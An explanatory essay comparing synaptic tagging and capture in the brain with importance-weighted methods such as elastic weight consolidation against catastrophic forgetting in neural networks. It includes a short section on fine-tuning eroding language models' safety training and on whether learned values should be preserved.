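# Importance-weighted consolidation in synapses and in neural network weights

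## What does it mean to protect what was learned by marking where it is stored?

Importance-weighted consolidation selectively protects the connections that earlier learning depends on most. Brains and artificial neural networks both store what they learn in the strengths of their connections, and both keep changing those strengths as they learn more. A mechanism that held the most important connections in place and left the others free to change could preserve old learning while still allowing new learning. Neuroscientists have looked for such mechanisms in synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. In machine learning, the best-known example is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) presented as an analogue of the biological process.

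### Synapses and weights

At a synapse, electrical activity in one neuron releases chemicals called neurotransmitters into a narrow gap, and receptors on a second neuron respond to them. *Dynamic Control of Synaptic Adhesion and Organizing Molecules in Synaptic Plasticity* estimates that the human brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses. Their strengths can change with learning and experience, a capacity called plasticity. The most studied form is long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in synaptic strength after intense activity. Long-term depression is the corresponding decrease.

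The usual trigger for LTP is a receptor that works as a coincidence detector. Its channel opens only if neurotransmitter binds to it while the receiving neuron is already strongly excited. Calcium then flows in and starts the chemical changes that strengthen the synapse. Only synapses that took part in the activity grow stronger. Early LTP fades within hours. Late LTP usually needs new proteins and can persist for weeks or longer; *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) cites a case of at least a year. Over minutes to hours, synaptic consolidation turns a temporary change in a synapse into a lasting one. It differs from systems consolidation, which *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) describes as the passage of memories from quick-learning parts of the brain to slow-learning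 ones.

The hypothesis that memories are stored in synapses is well supported but not proven. In one experiment that Abraham and colleagues review, researchers gave animals foot shocks while using light to stimulate the auditory pathway into the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The animals learned to fear the stimulation. A pattern of light that weakened the pathway's synapses removed the fear, and a pattern that strengthened them restored it. Almost nobody has managed to create a memory in an untrained animal by setting its synapses directly.

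The corresponding part of an artificial neural network is a weight, which is much simpler. It is a number that multiplies the signal passing from one unit to the next. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, contrast it with the synapse, whose internal biochemistry has its own state and dynamics. A weight also does not fade. It keeps its value after training stops, until someone trains the network again.

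### How new training erases old

Training begins with a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

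These steps, repeated over many examples, move the network downhill in a loss landscape with one dimension for each weight. The landscape depends on the data, so when the data change, the valleys move, and the new slopes don't indicate where the old valleys were.

Zenke and Laborieux illustrate the consequence with handwritten digits. A network first learns to tell zeros from ones (task A), reaching close to 100% accuracy. It then trains only on twos and threes (task B). Its accuracy on B rises, but its accuracy on A falls close to 50%, the level expected from guessing between two digits. This sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains only on new data is called catastrophic forgetting.

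An example with two weights shows the mechanism. Let the loss on task A be (w₁ − 1)², which is zero when w₁ = 1 and doesn't depend on w₂. Let the loss on task B be (w₁ + w₂ − 3)². Suppose training on A leaves the weights at (1, 0). The slope of B's loss is the same for both weights, so gradient descent on B moves them by equal amounts and ends at (2, 1). This solves B but raises the loss on A from 0 to 1. The point (1, 2) would have solved both tasks, but B's loss is zero at both points, so training on B alone doesn't favor (1, 2).

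Real networks have the same kind of unused solution. The digit network learns all ten digits easily if its training mixes them together, so it had the capacity for both tasks. The severity of the forgetting still surprised researchers. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues expected that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones. Three years later McCloskey and Cohen showed that the changes do not cancel out, and that even a little training on new data drastically damaged what the network had already learned, according to the history in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024).

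Marking is one remedy. In the two-weight case, if a mark held w₁ near 1, training on B would change w₂ instead and end at (1, 2). The main alternatives are replay and output-matching penalties. Replay trains the network on stored or generated examples of old data together with the new data. An output-matching penalty adds a term to the loss that grows as the network's outputs on chosen inputs change, whichever weights move.

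### Stability and plasticity

Any protection of old learning can interfere with new learning, a problem researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. At the extremes, a fully plastic network scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, and a fully rigid network scores the reverse. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that both networks have the same average score.

For very simple synapses one can calculate the trade-off. Suppose that each synapse has only two strengths, and that storing a memory flips each of N synapses with probability q. The memory's trace starts at a strength of about qN, against background noise of about √N. Every later memory flips some of the same synapses again, so after n of them the trace has shrunk by a factor of e^(−qn). It sinks into the noise when

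n ≈ ln(q√N) / q.

The formula is a scaling law with its constants left out, so its results are mainly useful for comparing cases. With a million synapses and q = 0.1, a trace lasts through about 46 later memories. Lowering q to 0.01 extends this to about 230, but the trace starts at a tenth of the strength. Adding synapses helps little, since having a hundred times as many at q = 0.1 only raises the number of later memories from 46 to 69. Zenke and Laborieux call this logarithmic dependence troubling, because the number of synapses should be the great advantage of storing memories in them.

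The dilemma is weaker in a network with spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on English and Spanish text, then trained them further on Spanish with an output-matching penalty to protect their earlier learning. A model that had seen 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight in its first training improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. One that had seen 17,000 per weight was close to capacity and could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. These results suggest that the trade-off is unavoidable only near the limit of capacity. Below that limit, whether the model forgets depends on whether training includes any signal about the old data.

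Marking is meant to supply such a signal for each weight, and it depends on the differences between weights. In the two-weight example, an equal pull on both weights might stop the descent on B at (1.5, 0.5), with some loss remaining on each task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar result in real networks trained on a series of digit tasks with shuffled pixels. A uniform penalty on weight changes slowed forgetting of the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly.

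### What "important" leaves open

Saying that a mark protects the important connections doesn't explain what sets the mark, what the mark does, or what it is supposed to preserve. People who compare synapses with weights can easily end up answering one of these questions for the brain and a different one for the network.

In the brain, recent activity marks a synapse with a synaptic tag, a temporary local state that lets it capture the proteins needed for lasting change. A different, stronger experience hours earlier or later may trigger the production of those proteins. Abraham and colleagues suggest that this could link ordinary events to emotionally charged ones close to them in time. A synapse may therefore undergo lasting change even if little depends on it. In EWC and related methods, the mark is an importance score, a number for each weight that estimates how much earlier performance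 depends on it. The estimate is specific to the data and performance measure used, so a weight can score low because the behaviour it supports never came up in the data.

A mark can also either make a change last or make further change harder. Tagging does the first, since it affects whether a new change persists or fades. The second is a form of metaplasticity, a lasting change in how readily a synapse will change. The cascade model, published by Fusi and colleagues in 2005, shows how this might work. Each synapse in the model is either weak or strong, and each strength has a series of progressively deeper hidden states. A further strengthening event moves an already strong synapse into a deeper state without changing its strength, and the chance that a later event will weaken it falls exponentially with depth.

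The importance scores in artificial networks have the second effect. A weight does not fade if left alone, so a mark that only prevented fading would be useless. Van de Ven and colleagues accordingly link these methods to metaplasticity. Kirkpatrick and colleagues say that synaptic consolidation in the brain has the same effect, leaving synapses less plastic. Their evidence includes work on mice in which learning a skill enlarged some dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry synapses. The enlarged spines survived when the mice learned other tasks, and the mice lost the skill when experimenters erased those spines. This is good evidence that the skill depended on the spines, but weaker evidence that the spines resisted change, because they would also have survived if the later tasks had used other synapses.

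The candidates so far for what the mark should preserve have been a memory (this stimulation precedes a shock) and a skill (telling zeros from ones). A value is a third, harder candidate.

### Values, and two ways to lose them

Values are what a person or model reliably prefers, pursues and refuses across situations. This breadth separates them from habits and local rules. Honesty, for example, may be relevant at work or school, in sport and in politics (European Social Survey, *ESS core questionnaire human values*, 2023). The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) lists six features of values, including that they are beliefs tied to feeling and that they serve as standards for judging things. The definition above leaves out feeling, so it can cover a language model without our having to decide whether the model feels anything. Neuroscience also uses the word in a narrower sense, in which the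 "value" of a tone that predicts food is the reward an animal has come to expect from it. An animal could retain many such associations without having anything we would call honesty.

A value such as honesty is awkward to mark because it is so broad. For a skill such as digit recognition, we can check which weights the results on a test set depend on, but no fixed list of situations can serve as a test set for honesty.

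Another difficulty concerns the later learning itself. Learning to recognize twos and threes doesn't contradict what the network knew about zeros and ones, so the loss of task A was an accident that better weight changes would have avoided. A model can also lose its values by accident. Developers commonly train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, and its users may then fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes how even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken the refusals, because the weight changes do damage that learning the content doesn't require. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as catastrophic forgetting and reports that the loss is worse when the data contain harmful examples.

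A dataset in which the model complies with dangerous requests can erode refusal by accident, but it also directly teaches the opposite. In the two-weight example, this would be a task whose loss is (w₁ + 1)², which is lowest at w₁ = −1, while task A needs w₁ = +1. The spare weight doesn't help, because no value of w₁ satisfies both tasks. A penalty on changes to w₁ can only set a compromise between −1 and +1, and whoever chooses the penalty's strength decides how close w₁ stays to its earlier value. In practice, accidental forgetting and contradiction may be hard to separate. For example, every answer in a set of cheerful replies to cooking questions rewards compliance, even though the set contains no argument against refusing anything.

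Remedies for forgetting have mostly addressed accidental loss, and *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to whether these remedies preserve safety training than to whether they preserve tasks. When later training contradicts earlier training, the later lesson may be the right one. A person raised to value obedience may find good reasons to value it less. Facts go out of date and skills need correcting too, so values differ only in degree, but a test score cannot settle a dispute over what to aim for. A mark on a connection records only how much earlier learning depended on it, so it cannot show whether that learning should be kept.

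Protecting what an animal has learned can keep it from adapting when the task changes. In the Morris water maze, a rodent learns to swim to a hidden platform, and in the reversal phase the experimenter moves the platform elsewhere. Abraham and colleagues cite an experiment in which a drug that prevented the animals' synapses from undoing their earlier LTP also blocked reversal learning.

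## How does a synapse become marked for lasting change?

A neuron makes most of the new proteins for late LTP in its cell body, which can be hundreds of micrometres from the synapse that will use them. Most of the relevant experiments use pyramidal cells in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, which is needed for some kinds of memory. One of these cells may have more than 10,000 synapses, but LTP stays confined to those that took part in the activity. The new proteins must therefore take effect only at those synapses.

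The cell might send each protein to a particular synapse, but this would require a very elaborate transport system. It might instead make the proteins right beside the active synapse. Dendrites, the branches that carry most of a neuron's synapses, do contain the machinery for this, and Abraham and colleagues note that one form of late LTP uses proteins made there from RNA already present. Or the proteins might go everywhere and make every synapse on the cell easier to change. In 1997 Uwe Frey and Richard Morris proposed another possibility, that the proteins go everywhere but take effect only at synapses that recent activity has tagged.

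### Tagging and capture

On this hypothesis, activity at a synapse produces early LTP and sets a synaptic tag, neither of which needs new protein. Strong activity also starts chemical signals that reach the cell body and trigger the production of plasticity-related products (PRPs), the newly made proteins and RNAs that can stabilise a synapse. The PRPs spread through the cell, tagged synapses capture them, and early LTP becomes late LTP. If no PRPs arrive before the tag decays, the synapse returns to its earlier strength.

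*Synapse-specific stabilization of plasticity processes* (Barco, Lopez de Armentia and Alarcon, 2008) points out that, under tagging and capture, a synapse needs both a tag and plasticity-related proteins (PRPs), but different events can supply them. Neuroscientists had previously thought of synaptic activity, protein production and stabilisation as a sequence in which each step led to the next.

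The hypothesis implies two thresholds, a low one for setting a tag and a higher one for making PRPs. A computational model in *Induction and Consolidation of Calcium-Based Homo- and Heterosynaptic Potentiation and Depression* describes the supply of PRPs, P, with an equation that simplifies to

dP/dt = −P/τ + k · Θ(Σ|Δwᵢ| − θ).

Δwᵢ is how far the strength of synapse i is from its starting value, θ is the threshold for production, and Θ is a switch that equals 1 when the bracket is positive and 0 otherwise. While the total change across the synapses exceeds θ, the cell makes PRPs at rate k. Once the total falls below θ, production stops and the supply decays with time constant τ. Because the model adds up the changes at all the synapses, P doesn't depend on which of them caused production.

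*State Based Model of Long-Term Potentiation and Synaptic Tagging and Capture* points out that, in these experiments, stimulation that crosses the higher threshold mainly makes the change in a synapse's strength last longer, rather than making it larger. Many models instead assume that more stimulation produces a larger change.

### Two pathways into the same cells

In *Synaptic tagging and long term potentiation* (1997), Frey and Morris tested the idea in slices of rat hippocampus. They placed two stimulating electrodes so that each activated a separate set of incoming fibres to the same population of CA1 cells. They measured the strength of each pathway with occasional test pulses, since stronger synapses produce a steeper electrical response in the receiving cells.

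Strong stimulation consisted of three trains of 100 pulses each, at 100 pulses per second, typically 10 minutes apart. According to *Heterosynaptic Plasticity and the Experience-Dependent Refinement of Developing Neuronal Circuits*, this produces late LTP that lasts at least eight hours, while a single train produces early LTP that lasts three to five hours.

In the central experiment, Frey and Morris strongly stimulated pathway 1. After 35 minutes they added anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis, and 25 minutes after that they strongly stimulated pathway 2. Both pathways developed late LTP, which normally requires new proteins, even though the cells could hardly make any by the time pathway 2 was stimulated. Pathway 2 presumably used proteins that the cells had made in response to the stimulation of pathway 1.

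This result alone might only mean that the drug had failed. Frey and Morris therefore strongly stimulated other slices under anisomycin without first stimulating another pathway, and these slices showed only early LTP, lasting less than four hours. *Long-Lasting LTP Requires Neither Repeated Trains for Its Induction Nor Protein Synthesis* later cited work in which anisomycin severely depressed electrical activity in the rat hippocampus, which could impair memory whether or not proteins matter. But general suppression should have harmed pathway 2 regardless of what had happened to pathway 1, and the control suggests that the earlier stimulation made a difference. The paper also reports long-lasting LTP after a single train without new protein, so the requirement for new protein may hold only under some conditions.

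Frey and Morris also ran a version without the drug. They strongly stimulated pathway 1, then weakly stimulated pathway 2. The weak stimulation would ordinarily produce only early LTP, but here it produced late LTP. When they reduced the stimulation of pathway 2 to a single train of 11 pulses, that pathway strengthened only briefly, even though pathway 1 had received the same strong stimulation. So a synapse needs enough activity of its own to set a tag, and PRPs do not stabilise every synapse on the cell, or even every recently active one.

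These results are hard to explain if the proteins were addressed to the synapses of pathway 1, or made and used only beside them, because the proteins would then not have helped pathway 2. The proteins could still simply make all synapses easier to change, provided that 11 pulses fall short of even the lowered threshold.

### Weak stimulation first

The remaining explanation, called sensitisation, requires no tag. If strong stimulation lowers the threshold for late LTP across the whole cell, weak stimulation afterwards may be enough to produce it. Weak stimulation beforehand should not produce late LTP, because the threshold had not yet dropped.

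Frey and Morris (1998), in *Weak before strong*, therefore reversed the order, stimulating pathway 2 weakly before stimulating pathway 1 strongly. Pathway 2 developed late LTP when the interval was 5 minutes or 1 hour, but the effect was weaker or absent at 2 or 4 hours. The late LTP in pathway 2 also depended on protein synthesis during the strong stimulation, so electrical activity alone could not have caused it. The synapses of pathway 2 must have kept some trace of the weak stimulation for at least an hour, separate from the proteins that arrived later.

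Barco and colleagues call the weak-before-strong experiments arguably the strongest evidence for tagging and capture, and they list replications by several laboratories. One was in the sea slug *Aplysia*, where a single pulse of serotonin strengthens a connection briefly, while five spaced pulses can strengthen it for more than a week. When one branch of a neuron received five pulses, a single pulse on the opposite branch also had a lasting effect, whether it came before or after the five. *Synaptic tagging and capture in the living rat* (Shires, da Silva and colleagues, 2012) reported the effect in both orders in intact rats, so it is not just a product of cutting the hippocampus into slices.

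### How long the two parts last

The order of stimulation matters for measuring the time window, because each order tests a different lifetime. Let d be the time from the strong stimulation to the weak one, with a negative value if the weak one came first. If we ignore the time that the cell takes to make and distribute PRPs, capture requires

−(lifetime of the tag) < d < (time for which PRPs remain available).

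Barco and colleagues estimate that weak stimulation can lead to lasting change at a synapse if it comes no more than one to two hours before strong stimulation, or no more than two to three hours after it.

Chong, Ang and Sajikumar (2025), in *Beyond boundaries*, found a much longer right-hand limit. They used slices from male mice, with the same kind of strong stimulation as Frey and Morris and a weak stimulation of 21 pulses. The strength of the weakly stimulated pathway at the end of each recording, with 100% as its strength before stimulation, was as follows:

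| Stimulation | Final strength of the weakly stimulated pathway |
|---|---|
| Weak only | 105% |
| Strong, then weak after 0.5 hours | 152% |
| Strong, then weak after 3 hours | 141% |
| Strong, then weak after 6 hours | 150% |
| Strong, then weak after 9 hours | 149% |
| Weak, then strong after 0.5 hours | 135% |
| Weak, then strong after 3 hours | 96% |

The last two rows agree with earlier estimates of how long the tag lasts. The 9-hour result is surprising, and the true limit may be even later, because Chong and colleagues tested no longer interval. Each row is based on only seven or eight slices. In the 3-, 6- and 9-hour experiments, the recordings also seem to end about three hours after the weak stimulation, which is a short follow-up for a change defined by its persistence.

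The nine hours may reflect how long PRPs remain available, or how long strong stimulation leaves other synapses on the cell easier to change. Chong and colleagues found evidence for the second effect. A train of 14 pulses strengthened a pathway for less than half an hour, both on its own and when strong stimulation of the other pathway followed an hour later. When the strong stimulation came first, the same 14 pulses produced lasting LTP. This looks like the sensitisation that Frey and Morris had argued against, but working alongside tagging. Chong and colleagues suggest that it might even let the weakly stimulated synapses trigger PRPs of their own, though they did not test this by blocking protein synthesis during the weak stimulation.

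In living animals the window seems to be narrower. *Temporal Flexibility in Associative Memory* (2025), a published comment on the work, notes that behavioural studies consistently find this, and suggests that neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust the activity of many synapses at once, may help limit the window. Chong and colleagues also note that in behavioural experiments, a strong event two to three hours before a weak learning task no longer improves memory for the task. A slice has lost its connections with the rest of the brain, including those that may normally close the window. Slices are also cooler than a living brain (32 °C here), which could slow the decay of tags and proteins. The nine-hour window is therefore better evidence of what hippocampal cells can do in a dish than of how far apart two experiences can be for one to improve memory of the other.

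The tag's lifetime can also vary. *Synapses tagged, memories kept* (Bin Ibrahim, Wang and Sajikumar, 2024) describes experiments in which slow stimulation within 5 minutes of LTP induction erased both the tag and the LTP. The same stimulation given 10 or 15 minutes after induction no longer prevented LTP. Activating ryanodine receptors, which release calcium from stores inside the cell, can make tags last about four hours.

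### What the tag and the products might be

"Tag" and "PRP" name roles, and experiments so far show that something fills each role without identifying it. Bin Ibrahim and colleagues restate three criteria for a tag molecule. It must be active only at the stimulated synapse, its activity must be temporary and reversible, and it must interact with PRPs. Candidates include protein kinase A, the receptor TrkB, the actin filaments that give dendritic spines their shape, and CaMKII, an enzyme that calcium activates when LTP begins. Nobody has conclusively shown that any of them is the tag. Drugs that block these molecules also disturb other processes in the cell, and some of the candidates also help trigger PRP production. Bin Ibrahim and colleagues think the tag is more likely to be a state of the synapse, involving a complex of several proteins.

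The case for CaMKII has recently become stronger. In 2010, Redondo, Okuno and colleagues had already presented evidence that tagging and the supply of PRPs depend on different pathways within CaMKII's enzyme family. In *Dissecting the molecular triggers of early and late long-term potentiation*, Wang, Schweizer and colleagues (2026) used light to make connected neurons fire together in cultured slices of rat hippocampus. In some of the receiving neurons, the light also switched off CaMKII during the pairing. Synapses onto these neurons showed no early LTP after 25 minutes, but they were stronger three days later.

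With CaMKII working, the paired synapses ended up stronger than a control pathway onto the same neurons, which had weakened. Blocking CaMKII removed this difference, and the strengthening became general. This would be expected if CaMKII helps set the tag, since the neurons would still make PRPs but nothing would confine their effects to the paired synapses. The comparison used only six to eight cultures per group, with a p-value of 0.044, so it needs repeating.

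The experiment also complicates the usual account, in which late LTP develops out of early LTP, because it suggests that late LTP can appear without any early LTP. When Wang and colleagues instead switched on CaMKII with light, they produced early LTP and larger spines, but the gain in strength was gone by the next day. They conclude that early and late LTP begin through separate, parallel processes. The phrase "early LTP becomes late LTP" may therefore describe changes in the measured strength of a pathway better than it describes the chemistry.

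The best-known candidate for a PRP is PKMζ (protein kinase M zeta), an enzyme that stays active once the cell has made it and helps to keep extra neurotransmitter receptors at the synapse. Strong stimulation increases its production, but weak stimulation does not. The usual PKMζ blocker, a peptide called ZIP, reverses late LTP, though researchers have questioned whether it acts only on PKMζ. Mice without PKMζ can still maintain late LTP and long-term memories with the help of a related enzyme. PKMζ therefore probably contributes to lasting change in normal animals, but it isn't essential. Other PRPs, such as the growth factor BDNF, probably matter too.

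A PKMζ molecule lasts only a few days, so it couldn't maintain a month-old memory by itself. Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, propose that PKMζ binds to KIBRA, a protein on the receiving side of the synapse, and that pairs of the two form larger clusters, which hold new molecules in place as old ones break down. To test this, they trained mice to avoid part of a rotating arena and four weeks later injected the hippocampus with ζ-stat, a drug that interferes with the binding. Two days later, these mice had lost the memory, while mice given a control injection had kept it.

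This is good evidence that the binding matters for old memories, though each group had only five mice. In earlier work by the same researchers, ζ-stat had no effect on memory in mice without PKMζ, which makes a general toxic effect unlikely. The clusters are more speculative, since Hsieh and colleagues predicted their structure with the program AlphaFold 3 and did not observe it in synapses. Other laboratories have found that KIBRA matters for memory, but not necessarily through this mechanism. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* reviews animal experiments in which removing KIBRA or adding too much of it impaired memory. In *KIBRA repairs synaptic plasticity and promotes resilience to tauopathy-related memory loss*, an abnormal form of the protein tau prevented PKMζ from increasing in the spines of cultured neurons, and a fragment of KIBRA restored the increase.

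Hsieh and colleagues call KIBRA a synaptic tag too, but its interaction with PKMζ lasts at least a month, far longer than the tag in Frey and Morris's experiments. Hsieh and colleagues estimate that working clusters begin to form two to three hours after stimulation, around the time the temporary tag has faded. If they are right, KIBRA would help maintain the change after capture, and something else, perhaps involving CaMKII, would mark the synapse before capture.

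### When the products run short

Because the synapses on a cell draw on the same plasticity-related proteins (PRPs), stabilising some synapses can leave too few PRPs for others. Fonseca, Nägerl and colleagues (2004), in *Competing for memory*, reduced protein synthesis in hippocampal slices that already had long-term potentiation (LTP) on one pathway. When they then induced more LTP on an independent pathway, the earlier LTP declined. They called this competitive maintenance.

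Old synapses outside the newly stimulated pathway weakened, apparently because the newly stimulated ones had taken proteins that the old ones needed. Catastrophic forgetting, by contrast, comes from changing weights that the old task depended on. A commentary on the paper, *THE SYNAPSE THAT LOST THE BATTLE*, suggests that such competition might explain why new learning can interfere with old memories, but calls the idea "highly speculative". Fonseca and colleagues had to restrict protein synthesis to see the effect, and it is unclear how often PRPs become that scarce in a healthy brain.

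Competition of this kind also implies that late LTP must be maintained. According to *A computational model to explore how temporal stimulation patterns affect synapse plasticity*, Fonseca and colleagues saw late LTP disappear even four hours after induction. Other researchers have found that blocking protein synthesis more than four and a half hours after induction does not disrupt it. How a synapse maintains late LTP remains an open question.

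Synapses that strengthen earlier sometimes capture the available plasticity-related proteins (PRPs) and leave too few for later ones. Bin Ibrahim and colleagues describe this in experiments with three pathways active at about the same time. In some cases, none of the pathways achieved late long-term potentiation (LTP). The outcome seems to depend on the timing and on how many PRPs the cell makes, which neuromodulators such as dopamine can increase. None of these experiments suggests that PRPs go preferentially to the synapses whose loss would do the most harm.

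### Eligibility and importance

In the slice experiments, synapses acquired tags and underwent lasting change even though the electrical pulses represented nothing and the tissue had no task to perform or behaviour to control. These effects depended only on how strongly the synapses had been active and whether PRPs were available soon enough. A tag makes a synapse eligible for stabilisation but does not indicate how much existing knowledge depends on that synapse.

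Suppose one synapse on a neuron is essential to a skill that a person learned last year, but it has been quiet all afternoon and has no tag. Another synapse on the same neuron helped the person notice a parked bicycle, shortly before something unusual made the neuron produce PRPs. The second synapse captures the PRPs, although the person could forget the bicycle without losing anything. The first may already be stable for other reasons, but nothing in the afternoon's chemistry reflects its importance to the skill. Measuring that importance would require an estimate of how much worse the person would perform if the synapse changed, and neither the synapse's recent activity nor the total change across the cell provides one.

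Tagging may still be a useful rule of thumb, because a tag may correlate with importance. What happens close to a significant event is probably more worth remembering than what happens on an uneventful day, and synapses in frequent use have more chances to capture PRPs. But the correlation comes from the timing of events and concerns whether a new change is likely to be useful later, whereas an importance score measures what performance already depends on.

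Capture protects a synapse's strengthening from fading or reversal, but still allows the synapse to be strengthened further. Barco and colleagues report that stimulation which can undo early LTP has no effect on LTP after capture. Early LTP temporarily prevents a pathway from being strengthened again, whereas a pathway with late LTP can undergo further LTP.

Synapses that have just weakened can also acquire tags. Bin Ibrahim and colleagues describe experiments in which PRPs from the strengthening of one pathway stabilised long-term depression in another. The tag therefore helps preserve whatever change has just occurred, even if that change damaged something older. In the two-weight example, if training on task B set a mark that worked like a synaptic tag, the mark would help keep w₁ at 2, the value that damaged performance on task A.

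## How does emotional arousal influence which memories are kept?

In the slice experiments, cells made PRPs when an experimenter stimulated them strongly. In a living animal, the supply of PRPs also depends on what the animal is experiencing. According to *Predatory Odor Exposure as a Potential Paradigm for Studying Emotional Modulation* (Peshev, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024), activity at hippocampal synapses cannot trigger PRP production on its own. Consolidation also requires the stress hormone cortisol and neuromodulators such as noradrenaline and dopamine, which the brain receives in larger amounts during emotional or novel events. Arousal could therefore affect which synapses undergo lasting change.

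### From the adrenal glands to the amygdala

A fright makes the adrenal glands release adrenaline at once and cortisol (corticosterone in rats and mice) more slowly. Adrenaline cannot pass from the blood into the brain, so a nerve has to carry the signal. *A vagal route to memory* (Szeska, Ventura-Bort et al., 2025) describes the probable route. Adrenaline excites fibres of the vagus nerve, which runs from the internal organs to the brainstem. These fibres connect, through a relay, to the locus coeruleus, a small group of neurons that is the brain's main source of noradrenaline. The locus coeruleus sends fibres to the hippocampus, the cortex and the basolateral amygdala, the part of the amygdala that matters most here.

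Experiments support several of these steps. Animals without adrenal glands remember emotional material poorly, and small doses of adrenaline reverse the deficit. In one experiment, rats learned to avoid an electric shock and then received 30 seconds of vagus nerve stimulation. They remembered the task better a day later, mainly at the middle of the three currents tested, so a stronger signal doesn't always produce a stronger memory. Results in people are less consistent. In a 1999 experiment, epilepsy patients with implanted vagus stimulators recognised more words if the device came on after they had studied them. A later experiment with similar patients found no immediate improvement.

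Cortisol's effect seems to depend on noradrenaline. Peshev and colleagues cite an experiment in which injecting rats with corticosterone improved their memory. The benefit disappeared if the experimenters also infused the basolateral amygdala with propranolol, which blocks the β-adrenergic receptors through which noradrenaline acts.

*Emotional enhancement of memory* (Tully and Bolshakov, 2010) reviews work in which a foot shock raised the level of noradrenaline in the rat amygdala by about 75%. Rats whose amygdala released more noradrenaline during training tended to remember the training better 24 hours later.

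Although noradrenaline reaches much of the brain, its effect on synapses can be selective. In the hippocampus, noradrenaline produced LTP when combined with mild electrical stimulation, but not alone. In the amygdala, Tully and Bolshakov found that noradrenaline allows LTP by reducing the inhibition that would otherwise prevent it. Noradrenaline therefore makes synapses easier to change, but, as with PRPs, a synapse must also be active itself.

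### Why researchers give the drug after training

Attention could explain the link between noradrenaline and later memory. A rat that found the shock more painful might release more noradrenaline and also pay closer attention, and the attention alone could account for its better memory. Giving the rat a drug before training wouldn't rule this out, because the drug might also change what the rat notices or feels.

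Researchers therefore often give the drug just after training and test memory a day or more later. A drug given after training cannot have changed how the animal attended to the event or first encoded it. The drug has also usually worn off before the test, so it is unlikely to affect performance directly. Any difference in memory probably arose during consolidation.

Many of these experiments use inhibitory avoidance, in which a rat receives a foot shock in a dark compartment and later shows that it remembers the shock by staying out. Infusing a β-blocker into the amygdala after training caused amnesia for the task, while drugs that activate β-adrenergic receptors improved memory.

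McReynolds and colleagues (2014), whose experiments Peshev and colleagues summarise, infused clenbuterol, one of these activating drugs, into the basolateral amygdala of rats after training. The drug improved memory for inhibitory avoidance and for novel object recognition, in which rats show that they remember an object by preferring to explore a new one. Synapses also contained more Arc, a protein that helps stabilise changes from learning. If the drug was unpleasant, it might simply have acted as further punishment in the avoidance task. This explanation is less plausible for the object task, which involves no punishment.

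The infusion improved object memory only in rats that were not already used to the experimental setting. McReynolds and colleagues suggest that the training itself must produce some arousal, which activates the hippocampus and other memory regions along with the amygdala. If so, activating the amygdala after a completely uneventful experience may do little to strengthen the memory.

Some results don't fit this account. Mice that cannot make noradrenaline have normal long-term fear memory after a single training trial. In another experiment, propranolol given after training had no effect on rats' fear memory. Tully and Bolshakov suggest that the mice may have compensated during development and that the dose of propranolol may have been too low. In people, however, propranolol removed the memory advantage of an emotional story over a closely matched neutral one without affecting memory for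 the neutral story.

The amygdala could improve memories stored elsewhere, or it could store them itself. For inhibitory avoidance, the evidence favours storage elsewhere. Chau and Galvez (2012) point out in *Amygdala's involvement in facilitating associative learning-induced plasticity* that rats with amygdala lesions made after training still avoid the dark compartment. In other experiments in rats, amygdala activation no longer improved object memory when the hippocampus was inactive.

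The evidence is less clear for fear of a particular sound. Rats with lesions of the basolateral amygdala freeze less when they hear a tone that once preceded a shock, even if the lesions are made 16 months after training. The amygdala may store the memory, or the rats may remember the tone but be unable to show fear. The second explanation fits the finding that inactivating the amygdala also reduces freezing in response to cat fur, which rodents fear without training.

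### Stimulating the human amygdala

*Direct electrical stimulation of the amygdala enhances declarative memory in humans* (Inman, Manns and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea in 14 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the amygdala for medical reasons. The patients looked at 160 pictures of neutral objects. For a randomly chosen half of the pictures, a weak current stimulated the amygdala for one second, starting as the picture disappeared. The patients later tried to tell the old pictures from new ones.

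Their scores combine the hit rate, the proportion of old pictures they recognised, with the false-alarm rate, the proportion of new pictures they wrongly called old:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. Someone who only guesses gets a score of 0, even if they say almost every picture is old.

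The next day, the average score was 1.60 for pictures followed by stimulation and 1.37 for the others (p = 0.003). For a patient with a false-alarm rate of 20%, these scores correspond to recognising about 78% and 70% of the old pictures. The average gain was about as large as the standard deviation of the gains across patients (Cohen's d = 0.99).

No patient reported any emotion from the stimulation, and in a separate test they couldn't tell when it was on. Feeling something and dwelling on it is therefore unlikely to explain why they remembered the pictures better. Pictures shown seconds before or after the ones paired with stimulation were a useful comparison, since a slow rise in stress hormones would have affected memory for them too.

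The experiment provides weaker evidence that the benefit developed during consolidation. On a test immediately after viewing, the scores were 2.68 with stimulation and 2.55 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. But this gain of 0.13 is not very different from the next day's 0.23, and the high immediate scores may have left little room for improvement. In the five patients whose hippocampal activity Inman and colleagues also analysed, the average gain was larger immediately (0.38) than a day later (0.22). When the researchers extended the sample to 31 patients, they again found an average benefit only after a day, but stimulation impaired memory in some patients.

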